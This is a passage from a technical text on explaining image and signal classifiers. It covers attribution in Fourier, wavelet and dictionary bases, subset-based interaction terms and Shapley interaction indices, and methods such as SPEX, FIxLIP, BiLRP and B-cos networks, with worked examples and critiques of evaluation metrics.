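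To score the coefficients, one puts T⁻¹ in front of the unchanged network as an extra layer. The combination g(z) = f(T⁻¹z) takes coefficients as its input and has exactly the same output as before, so the network needs no retraining. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, developed this idea for signals such as sound and heart recordings. By the chain rule, the slope for pattern k is

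∂g/∂zₖ = Σᵢ bₖ(i) · ∂f/∂xᵢ

where bₖ(i) is the pattern's value at pixel i. In other words, multiplying the ordinary gradient map by the pattern, pixel by pixel, and adding up the products gives the gradient for that pattern.

Integrated Gradients takes its usual form, with coefficients in place of pixels:

IGₖ = (zₖ − z′ₖ) · ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂zₖ (z′ + α(z − z′)) dα

For a linear transform such as the Fourier transform, fading in the coefficients produces the same series of images as fading in the pixels. The scores therefore still sum to f(x) − f(x′), but that total is split among coefficients instead of pixels.

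LRP takes one more step backwards. If Rᵢ is the score of pixel i, the score of pattern k is

Rₖ = zₖ Σᵢ bₖ(i) · Rᵢ/xᵢ

The total stays the same because the terms zₖbₖ(i) sum to xᵢ. The formula is undefined at black pixels, where both Rᵢ and xᵢ are zero. Vielhaben and colleagues set 0/0 to zero, which discards the slope at those pixels. Running Integrated Gradients directly on the coefficients keeps the slope, so the dark pixels of a black camera can contribute to a pattern's score, although each scores zero in a pixel map with a black baseline.

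Fourier coefficients are usually complex numbers, which record both the strength of a wave and its position. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026), in *Time series saliency maps*, extend Integrated Gradients to complex coefficients and prove that completeness still holds. Their formula amounts to scoring the cosine and sine parts of each wave separately and adding the two. They also show that, for the Fourier transform, the resulting scores are equivalent to those from a virtual inspection layer.

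### The eight alternating pixels again

For the row of eight pixels 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 and so on, the output was an alternating sum of the pixels divided by eight, or 0.1. The row is 0.5 times a constant pattern (1, 1, 1, 1, …) plus 0.1 times an alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1, …). The other six waves in the basis have coefficients of zero. Since the output equals the coefficient of the alternating wave, that wave scores 0.1 and every other wave scores zero. The absolute values of the pixel scores summed to 0.5.

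An even grey row contains no alternating wave, so its map is empty, as it should be. Choosing a black, grey or white baseline also no longer matters for this output, since none of them contains the wave. For the model that measures mean brightness, the constant pattern scores 0.5 and every other pattern scores zero. The two models' pixel maps were identical in absolute values, but their wave maps differ.

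Wavelets are a compromise between pixels and waves, because each is a short ripple that covers a limited area at one scale. The simplest kind, the Haar wavelet, compares the two pixels in each pair, then neighbouring pairs, then the two halves of the row. Here each of the four pairs has a coefficient of 0.1, half the difference between its pixels. The output is the average of these four coefficients, so each pair scores 0.025.

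If the model now squares its output, the result is 0.01. Expanding the square gives a product for every pair of pixels, so all 28 pairs interact. In the wave basis, the output is the square of one coefficient, so there are no interactions.

| Units | Non-zero scores for the plain sum | Interacting pairs after squaring |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | four of +0.075, four of −0.05 | 28 |
| Haar wavelets | four of +0.025 | 6 |
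| Waves | one of +0.1 | none |

When the output is squared, Integrated Gradients gives the pixels scores of +0.0075 and −0.005, a tenth of their scores for the plain sum. The two heat maps are identical after software rescales the colours.

### Interactions depend on the basis

The product of two distant pixels, x₁x₂, also becomes additive in a suitable basis. Let s = (x₁ + x₂)/2 and d = (x₁ − x₂)/2. Then

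x₁x₂ = s² − d²

If both pixels are light (+1), s scores 1 and d scores 0. If one is light and the other dark (−1), s scores 0 and d scores −1. These scores describe the function well because matching pixels raise the output and differing pixels lower it.

A map of one image still doesn't identify the function. The average of the two squares is s² + d², and the maximum of the two pixels is s + |d|, so they also give s a score of 1 when both pixels are light. The product differs from them only when one pixel is dark, because d then scores −1 for the product and +1 for the other two.

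For any output made up of squares and products of pairs of pixels, some basis removes every interaction, but no basis does this for the product of three pixels. A change of basis can also create interactions. The square of the first pixel in the row of eight involves no other pixel, but in the usual basis of cosine and sine waves it contains products of ten pairs of waves.

Whether there is an interaction therefore depends on both the function and the choice of units. Finding the basis for the two corners required knowing which two pixels to combine, which the pixel map did not show.

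### What frequency maps have revealed

Vielhaben and colleagues first tested their method on artificial signals of 2,560 points, using a small network trained to detect which of four frequencies were present. Scores for single points in time were almost uniform along the signal. In the frequency basis, 94% of the positive score fell on the correct frequencies when there was little noise, and 80% when there was a lot. For the plain gradient, the figures were 51% and 46%.

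They then examined a network that sorted heartbeats from electrocardiograms (ECGs) into five types with 95.3% accuracy. In a time map of a normal beat, the network seemed to rely on the sharp central spike, as a cardiologist might. In the frequency map, a large share of the score went to frequency zero, which is the mean of the signal. Frequency zero had the highest score in 44.3% of the test samples.

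This is the signal equivalent of a classifier that uses a photograph's overall brightness. Vielhaben and colleagues call it a shortcut, but the scores alone don't establish that. LRP multiplies by the coefficient, and a mostly positive signal has a large mean, so even a weak response to the mean can produce a high score. Adding a constant to the recordings and checking whether the predicted labels change would test this directly.

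They did have such a check in another experiment. They added noise to every recording of the spoken digit "zero" in the training data, and the resulting network labelled 98% of noisy recordings "zero", whatever the digit. This network's time maps looked almost the same as a normal network's, except in the silence before and after the word. Its frequency maps showed that it relied mainly on frequencies below 50 hertz, where the noise was.

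Kauffmann and colleagues studied anomaly detectors, which learn what normal images look like and flag unusual ones. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kauffmann's group used a two-dimensional Fourier basis and found that detectors were sensitive to whether images had antialiasing. Antialiasing is the smoothing that software applies when it shrinks an image, to prevent jagged edges and false patterns. According to Schnake and colleagues, only the frequency explanations revealed this sensitivity.

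Antialiasing weakens the highest spatial frequencies across the whole image, so a frequency map is well suited to showing it. A pixel map could at best highlight edges and textures everywhere, which a viewer would mistake for evidence about the object.

The disadvantage of a Fourier map is that it loses position. If a dog moves from the left of a photograph to the right against a plain background, the strength of every wave stays the same and only the phases change. Scoring the cosine and sine parts separately keeps the information about position, but a reader couldn't locate the dog from a table of phases.

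Cutting a signal into windows and transforming each one restores some information about position but blurs the frequencies. In the test with four frequencies, the correct share of the score fell from 94% to 80% when the windows were half the length of the signal, to 67% at a quarter, and to 36% at a tenth.

### Maps of scale

Blur Integrated Gradients keeps the pixels but changes the path from the baseline. Instead of fading in from black, the image starts fully blurred and gradually sharpens. If Lᵢ(σ) is the value of pixel i after a blur of width σ, its score is

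∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ · dLᵢ/dσ dσ, taken from the widest blur down to none

Summing all pixels' contributions at one level of blur shows how much of the output appears at that scale. The whole 0.1 for the alternating row appears at the finest scale. For mean brightness, nothing appears at any scale because blurring doesn't change the mean.

Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, score wavelet coefficients instead. A two-dimensional wavelet transform splits the image into a coarse version and three sets of detail (horizontal, vertical and diagonal), then splits the coarse version again. Their Wavelet Attribution Method computes gradients for the coefficients, in versions based on Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Two related methods, CartoonX and ShearletX, instead learn a mask over the coefficients. CartoonX uses wavelets, while ShearletX uses shearlets, which can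 follow slanted edges.

The version based on Integrated Gradients is complete. Kasmi and colleagues limit this guarantee to smooth wavelets, which would exclude the Haar wavelet. This restriction seems unnecessary, because pixel values depend linearly on the coefficients whatever the wavelet's shape.

Wavelet scores show where the evidence lies in an image and at what scale. In one example, a network recognised a solar panel in an aerial photograph but missed the same panel in a less noisy one. In the wavelet map of the first photograph, noise at the finest scale (details of 20 to 40 centimetres on the ground) had high scores. The second photograph lacked this noise. A pixel map gave little indication of why the network had missed the panel. This is only one pair of photographs, and adding the noise back to the second would be a stronger test of whether the network relied on it.

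Adding up the scores at each scale summarizes how much each scale matters across the whole image. On average over 1,000 ImageNet photographs, an ordinary ResNet relied more on fine detail than ResNets trained to resist small malicious changes to their input. Earlier studies had found the same by filtering frequencies out of the images.

A wavelet map is still partly local, however. In the row of eight, the single alternating wave became four equal scores. If a regular fine pattern fills a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, its evidence spreads over up to 12,544 positions in each set of finest details. Adding up the scores gives a total for that scale, but the total doesn't show whether the details form a regular pattern, film grain or fur.

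### Scores that are hard to compare

Kasmi and colleagues compared their method with others on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using the insertion and deletion tests. They also measured μ-Fidelity, the correlation between the total score of a set of features and the drop in output when those features are missing. These are the averages over four networks:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | μ-Fidelity (higher is better) |
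|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients on pixels | 0.150 | 0.149 | 0.228 |
| SmoothGrad on pixels | 0.149 | 0.140 | 0.222 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.406 | 0.299 | 0.164 |
| Wavelets, Integrated Gradients | 0.473 | 0.099 | 0.171 |
| Wavelets, SmoothGrad | 0.539 | 0.153 | 0.213 |

On one of the networks, EfficientNet, the two wavelet versions scored 0.419 and 0.447 for insertion and 0.049 and 0.097 for deletion.

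The large gains in the first two columns come partly from testing the wavelet method by inserting and deleting wavelet coefficients instead of pixels. A few hundred coarse coefficients form a blurred but often recognisable picture, while a few hundred pixels form scattered dots on black. Any ranking that put coarse coefficients first would therefore probably get a high insertion score, even if it ignored the network. On μ-Fidelity, both wavelet versions scored below Integrated Gradients on pixels.

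Switching between three kinds of wavelet left the insertion and deletion scores for images unchanged to eight decimal places. This is puzzling because removing the top coefficients of different wavelets leaves different images, whose scores should differ at least slightly. Kasmi and colleagues take the unchanged scores as a sign that the method is robust.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution for Diverse Modalities and Models*, included the control that the wavelet comparison lacked, a ranking by size alone. Their method, Fast Fourier Correlation, alters the image by a few steps of gradient descent so that the network's error falls, then compares the Fourier coefficients before and after. If F is the original coefficient and F + Δ the altered one, their formula simplifies to

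score = |F| + 2 · (the part of Δ that points in the direction of F)

The first term is the strength of the wave in the photograph, which does not depend on the network. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the gap between deleting the least important features first and deleting the most important first was 6.59 with the full method, 6.34 when waves were ranked by strength alone, and 2.87 with the best pixel method. Ranking by strength, without looking at the network, therefore gave more than nine tenths of the full method's advantage over pixels.

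This also affects how to read their best-known claim, that a vision transformer needs only 4% of Fourier features to classify 80% of ImageNet images correctly. The experiment measured how often the model's top prediction stayed the same as for the full image, whether or not that prediction was correct. The transformer reached 80% with the top 4% of coefficients, while a ResNet-50 needed 15% to reach the same rate.

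In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, 4% is about 2,000 coefficients per colour channel. Photographs concentrate most of their energy in a small number of low-frequency waves, so 2,000 strong waves can reproduce much of the picture. The result shows that the transformer tolerates the loss of many weak waves, but not that it bases its decision on those 2,000 when it sees the full image. Choosing the waves by strength alone might have worked nearly as well.

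Liu and colleagues also describe a transformer that mistook a kite, a bird of prey, for a bustard. Removing 15 waves from the image corrected the error. An image rebuilt from those waves showed a yellow background, which is common in photographs of bustards, while kites usually appear against blue sky. But across all misclassified images, removing the top-ranked waves corrected 25% to 28% of errors, not significantly better than removing the strongest waves.

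A fairer comparison keeps the basis fixed and changes only the ranking. Kechris and colleagues did this with a network that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. Deleting the top-ranked 3% of frequencies changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, while deleting a random 3% changed it by 8.5. The ranking clearly contained information about what the network used, although deleting strong frequencies would probably also have changed the estimate more than deleting random ones.

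### What removing a wave does to an image

Liu and colleagues argue that using frequencies solves the baseline problem, because setting a wave's strength to zero removes the wave completely, while a black pixel is still a pixel. But the arithmetic is the same, since setting a pixel to zero also removes one term from a weighted sum. The difficulty is that the resulting image is unlike any the network was trained on.

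Suppose a row of eight pixels is black except for a white first pixel (1, 0, 0, 0, …). The wave that alternates between +1 and −1 has a coefficient of ⅛ in this row. Removing it leaves ⅞, ⅛, −⅛, ⅛, −⅛ and so on. Faint stripes now cover pixels that were black, and three of the values are negative, which no camera can produce. Removing waves from a photograph can likewise cause ripples far from the object.

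Vielhaben and colleagues acknowledge that setting coefficients to zero causes unknown artefacts, which may differ between bases. In *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers*, Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues (2026) tested FreqRISE, which applies the random masks of RISE to frequencies, on sleep recordings. When they inserted its top-ranked coefficients, the network's average probability for the true class quickly reached 0.95, although its accuracy on full recordings was only 80%. The selected coefficients probably pushed the network towards the right answer more strongly than the full recording did, which does not show how the network reached its original answer.

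Frehr and colleagues' own method learns a mask over the coefficients and penalises the mask for keeping low-energy ones. On artificial telephone tones, where each class consists of two frequencies, 97% of the method's two top-ranked coefficients were correct, compared with 84% for LRP. On the sleep recordings and a set of spoken digits, no method was best by every measure. The energy penalty makes maps easier to read, but it would hide a weak signal even if the network relied on it.

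### Dictionaries of patterns

Fourier waves and wavelets come from mathematics and may not match anything a person would name. Schnake and colleagues let the analyst choose the patterns. Their method, DictXAI, uses a dictionary of patterns d₁, …, d_K, which can contain more patterns than the image has pixels. (Other methods learn dictionaries from a network's internal activations.) It first finds a small set of patterns that approximates the image, by minimising

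½ ‖Σⱼ αⱼdⱼ − x‖² + λ Σⱼ |αⱼ|

The first term penalises errors in the approximation, and the second sets most of the weights αⱼ to zero. Any part of the image the patterns don't reproduce becomes an extra pattern, the residual, so the network still receives the exact original image. Occlusion, Integrated Gradients or LRP then scores each αⱼ and the residual.

The dictionary may come from training images or from a formula. For handwritten digits, Schnake and colleagues learned 800 patterns that resemble pen strokes. They also built about 10,000 small striped patches with known positions, sizes and angles. The striped patches are easier to describe, but their average squared error was nearly twice that of the learned patterns.

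To compare dictionaries with other bases, they added a stripe, a dotted line or a signature to every training image of the digit 6. They removed the components that overlapped most with the added mark, retrained the network, and tested it on images where the mark no longer predicted the digit. For all three marks, using the learned dictionary brought accuracy within 0.7 percentage points of that of a network trained on clean images. With Fourier waves, wavelets and CartoonX, removal visibly distorted the digits, and for the stripe and the dotted line the retrained networks did no better than the original.

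This test favours the dictionary, which learned its patterns from images that already contained the marks. The marks were also visible and confined to one area, and waves that span the whole image are poorly suited to such marks. The procedure also used the known position of each mark to decide what to remove. The result is good evidence that a suitable dictionary can cleanly remove a known cue from an image, but it doesn't show that the scores would reveal an unknown one.

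In another experiment, Schnake and colleagues trained a network to tell narrow from wide heartbeat spikes in ECGs, a difference that is harder to show with scores for single points. LRP scores for single points highlighted the spikes in both classes but did not show that width mattered. The researchers also computed scores for a dictionary of 300,000 waveforms of known width. These suggested that the network detected wide spikes and defaulted to "narrow" when it found none. If so, noise that hides the spikes should make a "narrow" output more likely. Moderate noise did, although extreme noise reversed the effect. In a hospital, the network could therefore classify a noisy recording of a patient with wide spikes as normal.

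This method handles faint traces poorly because the penalty λ sets the coefficients of weak patterns to zero. If the patterns don't overlap and each has length 1, any pattern with a coefficient below λ goes entirely into the residual. A sensor trace could then receive a high score only as part of the residual.

### Choosing the basis

All these methods need someone to choose the units, and Kechris and colleagues warn that an unsuitable transform can still produce clean-looking maps that mislead. In their tests, no transform was best for every data set. For one set of epilepsy recordings, deleting features had several times more effect in a basis derived from the logarithm of the spectrum than in the Fourier basis, but the Fourier basis did better for measurements from computer chip manufacturing.

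Schnake and colleagues point out that the standard tests, which are based on removing pixels or drawing boxes around objects, assume that all explanations use the same units. These tests therefore also can't be used to choose between explanations in terms of waves, wavelets or pen strokes.

Attributing to the right basis also doesn't identify what caused the pattern. Lens blur, antialiasing, strong JPEG compression and fog all weaken the fine waves in an image, so a high score for fine waves could come from a network that responds to any of them.

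Some traces depend on exact values rather than on how strong a pattern is. JPEG compression writes each block of pixels as a sum of waves and rounds each wave's coefficient to a multiple of a fixed step. If the step is 4, a coefficient of 12 fits the trace and a coefficient of 13 does not, although the two waves are almost equally strong. Even an attribution map over JPEG's own coefficients would show which ones mattered, but not that the network's output depended on whether they were multiples of 4.

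## Separating single effects from joint effects

A pixel's score in a heat map mixes what the pixel contributes on its own with a share of what it contributes jointly with other pixels. An exact formula with one term for every subset of pixels separates the two for any network and image.

### One term for every subset

Let v(S) again be the output when only the pixels in S show their real values. The term for S is

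m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T), summed over every subset T of S

where |S| is the number of pixels in S. For one pixel, this is the output with only that pixel visible minus the output at the baseline. For a pair, it is

m({i, j}) = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅)

or what the two pixels add together beyond what each adds alone. For larger sets, the alternating signs remove the contributions of all smaller subsets without subtracting anything twice, which is the principle of inclusion and exclusion. The terms recover every output exactly:

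v(T) = Σ m(S), summed over every subset S of T

Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* that no other set of terms does this.

For the product of two distant light pixels with a grey baseline, the output is 1 when both pixels are visible and 0 otherwise. The single terms are therefore 0 and the joint term is 1. The formula also separates the product from the two functions that had the same Shapley values:

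| Output | Term for each pixel alone | Joint term | Shapley value of each pixel | Occlusion score of each pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 0 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| (x₁² + x₂²)/2 | ½ | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| max(x₁, x₂) | 1 | −1 | ½ | 0 |

The maximum has a negative joint term because the second light pixel adds nothing once the first is visible. The Shapley values follow from the terms:

φᵢ = Σ m(S)/|S|, summed over every set S that contains pixel i

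Each joint term is divided equally among its pixels, and the heat map shows only the sum of a pixel's single effect and its joint share. A score of ½ can therefore be a single effect of 0 plus a joint share of ½, a single effect of ½ plus a joint share of 0, or a single effect of 1 plus a joint share of −½. Occlusion gives each pixel the full value of every term that contains it, so it counts the product's joint term twice, once for each pixel.

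Fumagalli and colleagues illustrate the difference with the function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. If all three inputs are 1 and the baseline is 0, the first input contributes 1 on its own. Its Shapley value is 1 + ½ + ⅓, or about 1.83, and its occlusion score is 3.

### Functional ANOVA and the baseline

Statisticians split functions in the same way. Functional analysis of variance, or functional ANOVA, writes a function as a constant, plus a function of each input, plus a function of each pair, and so on:

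f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

An additive output has no terms for combinations of inputs. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that m(S) equals the ANOVA term for S at the chosen image if the missing inputs are filled in the same way for both. They compare three ways of filling them in: using a fixed baseline, drawing values from the data regardless of the visible inputs, and drawing values from the data given the visible inputs.

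The split between single and joint effects depends on the baseline. If the two pixels are light (+1) and the baseline is black (−1), the product x₁x₂ has a constant of 1, a term of −2 for each pixel and a joint term of +4. Each pixel's Shapley value is its own term plus half the joint term (−2 + 4/2 = 0), so these large effects cancel and the heat map was empty with this baseline.

Filling in hidden pixels based on the visible ones can produce a joint term even when the output is additive. Suppose the output is x₁ + x₂, and the two pixels vary around zero with equal spread and a correlation of 0.9. If both are 1 and only one is visible, the best linear guess for the other is 0.9, so the expected output is 1.9. With both visible it is 2, and with neither visible it is 0. The joint term is 2 − 1.9 − 1.9 + 0 = −1.8. Since the network only adds the two pixels, this term reflects the similarity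 of neighbouring pixels in photographs.

Functional ANOVA can also describe a whole data set. If the inputs are independent and the terms come from averaging over the data, the variances of the terms add up to the variance of the output. In the XOR task with two shapes, the four combinations of light and dark are equally common, so the joint term accounts for all the variance.

### Indices that stop at pairs

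An image of n pixels has 2ⁿ terms, so interaction indices usually report scores only for single inputs and small groups, and divide the larger terms among those scores. The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens introduced in 1999, averages a pair's joint effect over different sets of other visible inputs. *Faith-Shap* (2022) notes that the index's scores no longer sum to the total when interactions are included. For the product of two pixels, the single scores are ½ and ½ and the pair's score is 1, so they sum to 2 instead of 1.

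*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) keeps the sum correct by giving each single input only its own term, m({i}), and dividing the rest among the pairs. For the product of two light pixels, each pixel then gets 0 and the pair gets 1. For the product of three light pixels, each of the three pairs gets ⅓, although no pair has any effect without the third pixel. A list of pairs therefore doesn't show that an effect requires three pixels together, just as a heat map doesn't show that an effect requires two.

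Integrated Hessians, a method that Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, introduced, avoids subsets by applying Integrated Gradients to its own scores. It asks how much pixel j contributed to the score of pixel i. For two different pixels, the answer is

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ

All these scores, including each pixel's score with itself, sum to f(x) − f(x′).

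Janizek and colleagues tested Integrated Hessians on a two-input network that computes XOR, so its output is high only when exactly one input is on. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gave the same scores whether both inputs were off or both were on. Integrated Hessians distinguished the two cases because it assigned a negative interaction when both were on.

Integrated Hessians does not isolate joint effects as cleanly as m(S) does. For x₁x₂ with both pixels light and a grey baseline, the second derivative is 1 and αβ averages ¼. Each pixel's single score is ¼, and the pair gets ¼ in each order. Because the method fades both pixels in together, it assigns half the output to single effects, even though neither pixel changes the output alone.

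ReLU networks pose another difficulty because their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with a smooth curve before computing the scores, so strictly speaking, the explanation is of a slightly different network.

### Pairs that link two images

Some networks measure how similar two images are. They turn each image into a list of h numbers, multiply the lists entry by entry and add up the products:

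y = φ₁(x)φ₁(x′) + … + φₕ(x)φₕ(x′)

Every product needs both images, so the natural unit of explanation is a pair of positions, one in each image. BiLRP, the method of Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, runs layer-wise relevance propagation on each of the h numbers in both images, then combines the results:

Rᵢⱼ = Σₖ Rᵢₖ · R′ⱼₖ

Here Rᵢₖ is the score of pixel i in the first image for the k-th number, and R′ⱼₖ is the score of pixel j in the second. In ReLU networks without constant terms, the pair scores sum to the similarity y.

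Eberle and colleagues applied BiLRP to illustrations from astronomy textbooks of the 15th to 17th centuries. VGG-16 rated two illustrations as very similar although one was a rotated version of the other, which suggested that it could recognise rotated content. BiLRP showed that the similarity came mainly from fixed elements at the centre and the border, not from the rotated parts. In a pair of animal photographs, the network had matched a horse's muzzle to a sheep's head. Two separate heat maps could have highlighted the muzzle and the head, but could not have shown that the network matched them.

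Two images of 128 by 128 pixels have 268 million such pairs. Eberle and colleagues pooled the scores over squares of 8 by 8 pixels, which leaves 65,536 pairs. According to *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), researchers have since used BiLRP on text encoders.

### From pixels to patches

A 224 by 224 pixel image has 1.26 billion pairs of pixels. Computing m for all of them takes one run of the network per pair, or about two weeks at 1,000 runs per second, and each run shows the network two pixels on a blank background. The Shapley interaction index takes far longer because it also varies the other pixels. Janizek and colleagues estimated that a rough version would need 1,000 hours for 1,000 samples with only 500 inputs each.

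Most methods therefore use patches. A vision transformer typically has only 196 patches for such an image (*Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, 2022), which form 19,110 pairs. That is still too many subsets for an exact calculation, so *SVARM-IQ* (2024) merged a transformer's 144 patches into 9 or 16 groups to obtain exact values for comparison.

Patches work well when a feature depends on agreement between two corners, because the joint term links the two patches. But they bring back the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, and they hide every interaction between pixels in the same patch.

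Pairwise terms are also a poor fit for whole-image properties. Suppose an evenly lit image is divided into 196 patches, the baseline is black, and the output is the square of the mean brightness. Each patch's own term is 1/196² of the output, and each pair's term is 2/196². The joint terms make up 99.5% of the output, but they are spread equally over 19,110 pairs, so a list of the largest pairs would not describe them. If the image is written as a sum of waves, the same output is the square of one coefficient.

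*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) again works with single pixels. It starts from the pixel with the highest Integrated Gradients score in a region and adds pixels whose second derivative with that pixel exceeds a threshold. It favours pixels in the same region, as outlined by the segmentation model Segment Anything, so it too is biased towards local features. It then merges five such sets into one heat map, which no longer shows which pixels acted together.

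The resulting maps were the most faithful in the comparison, as measured by the drop in accuracy when the highest-scoring pixels were replaced. On ImageNet with VGG-16, they scored 0.34, compared with 0.13 for Integrated Gradients. The interactions may not be the main reason for this result. On MobileNet, the score stayed between 0.37 and 0.41 when the threshold was changed from 0.1 to 0.8, while starting from random pixels lowered the score on all four networks tested.

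### Searching for a few large interactions

If only a few interactions are large, a search can find them without testing every combination. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) expresses the output for any masked input as a sum over sets of inputs. Each set has a fixed weight, which is added or subtracted depending on whether an even or odd number of the set's members are visible. This is a Fourier transform over masks, not over the image. SPEX chooses its masks using an error-correcting code, of the kind used to recover messages from noisy signals, and then decodes the outputs to find the sets with large weights.

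SPEX handles about 1,000 inputs, whereas earlier interaction indices handled about 20. It predicted language models' outputs for masked texts up to 20% better than single-input scores did. The main tests used text, but in one example a model described a photograph as showing a dog playing with a basketball. Patches showing the dog and the ball contributed more together than separately, while parts of the dog were redundant with one another. Kang and colleagues infer that the model understood the dog's relation to the ball. A picture of the same dog asleep beside the ball would be a better test, because the joint effect alone doesn't show that the arrangement mattered.

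For 100 inputs, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces that about tenfold by using the fact that when a large set of inputs has a strong effect, its subsets usually do too. It fits decision trees to the model's outputs for random masks and extracts the interactions from the trees. In a test on CLIP, which rates how well a caption matches an image, the inputs were 60 to 85 patches and words, and about 200 terms were enough to describe the result.

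Decision trees work less well when the features in a joint effect have no effect individually or in smaller groups, as Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations. This happens, for example, with agreement between two light corners if masking turns a corner black. The output is 1 with both corners visible, −1 with either one masked, and 1 with both masked. Masking one corner therefore has no effect when averaged over the two states of the other, so neither corner is useful as a tree's first split. With a grey mask, each corner has an average effect, so whether ProxySPEX finds the interaction could depend on the mask's colour. SPEX doesn't rely on these smaller effects, but it can fail when there are many interactions of similar size.

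Both methods measure success by R², the share of the variation in outputs across random masks that an explanation predicts. Single scores can reach a high R² even when joint terms are large. For the squared mean brightness of 196 patches, an additive explanation reaches an R² of 0.997 if each patch is visible half the time, although joint terms make up 99.5% of the full output. This happens because nearly all the masked images have about the same mean brightness, and the square function is almost linear over such a narrow range.

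### Explaining image–text models

Interactions are especially useful for models such as CLIP, because a caption's words refer to different parts of the image. FIxLIP, which Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, introduced, masks random patches and words and fits a sum of single and pair terms to the resulting similarity scores:

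v(M) ≈ e₀ + Σ eᵢ + Σ eᵢⱼ

M is the set of visible patches and words, and the sums include only its members. Each patch or word stays visible with probability p. Setting p to 0.7 makes the explanation more accurate for lightly masked inputs, and setting it to 0.3 makes it more accurate for heavily masked ones.

An image of 196 patches and a caption of 30 word pieces have 226 parts, which form 25,425 pairs. Estimating the joint effect of every pair is feasible because CLIP processes images and captions separately. Running its two encoders on about 1,450 masked images and 1,450 masked captions takes 2,900 runs and gives 2.1 million image-caption combinations, roughly the number that Baniecki and colleagues used.

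To test the method, they combined four photographs into one image and wrote captions naming one to four of the objects. A pair score counted as correct if it was positive between a word and its own photograph or negative between a word and another photograph. These are the shares of correct scores, where a random method would get 0.25:

| Method | Scores | One object | Two objects | Four objects |
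|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | one per patch or word | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | one per patch or word | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| XCLIP | word–patch pairs only | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP | single scores and all pairs | 0.78–0.83 | 0.78–0.82 | 0.81–0.86 |

The first two methods were bound to do badly with several objects, because a single score per patch cannot show which word the patch matches. XCLIP did best with several objects but did worse than FIxLIP in insertion and deletion tests, probably because it leaves out single effects and pairs within the image. FIxLIP became less faithful as the number of patches grew.

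In one example, the strongest interaction FIxLIP found was between the word "doll" in the caption and a patch of the photograph showing the word "dollar", so CLIP had rated the caption as a good match partly for the wrong reason. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies the method to a model for medical images and text, where such a mistake could be more serious.

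### B-cos networks

Another approach is to build a network whose computation reduces to an exact sum over pixels. *B-cos Networks* (2022) replaces the usual weighted sum in each unit with

‖w‖ · ‖x‖ · |cos θ|^B · sign(cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the input x and the unit's weights w. With B = 1, this is the ordinary weighted sum w·x. With a larger B, the unit responds strongly only if the input closely matches its weights, so training pushes the weights to resemble the patterns they detect.

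The formula equals |cos θ|^(B−1) times w·x, which is a weighted sum whose weights depend on the input. As *COMIX* (2025) explains, all the layers therefore collapse into one linear map for each image:

f(x) = W(x) · x

Multiplying each pixel by its weight in W(x) gives scores that sum exactly to the output, without a baseline or an approximation. The map of these scores is faithful in the sense that it summarises the network's calculation for that image.

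A B-cos network's attribution map gives one score per pixel, computed from weights W(x) that change with the image. For example, suppose a single unit with B = 2 has two inputs, each with a weight of 1/√2. If both inputs are 1, the output is 1.41 and each input scores 0.71. Setting the second input to zero reduces the output to 0.5, a drop of 0.91. The score underestimates this drop because 0.41 of the output is a joint effect that requires both inputs, and the map divides it equally between them.

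### Reading a list of pairs

A list of 19,110 scores is too long to read, and Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder to interpret than single scores. Baniecki and colleagues suggest three displays. The first draws lines for the strongest pairs. The second shows a heat map of the interactions between a word or patch the user selects and all the others. The third searches for groups of patches and words that together produce an especially high or low similarity.

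The second display is probably the easiest to read, and it would work for two matching corners, since selecting one would highlight the other. But the user has to know which patch to select. An ordinary heat map may not help them choose, because converting pairs back to single scores adds a fraction p of all a patch's pair terms to that patch's score. For the product of two pixels with p = ½, each pixel again gets ½.

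Pair scores also depend on the colour that replaces a masked patch. For vision transformers, *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (2024) recommends blocking attention to the masked patches instead. This avoids choosing a colour, but the network still has to process an image with missing patches.

A pair term also doesn't show which relation the network computes between the two places. When both pixels are light and the baseline is grey, the smaller of the two pixel values, min(x₁, x₂), has single terms of 0 and a joint term of 1, and so does their product. But when both pixels are dark, the product is 1 and the minimum is −1.

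## Decomposing the network's internal representation into concepts

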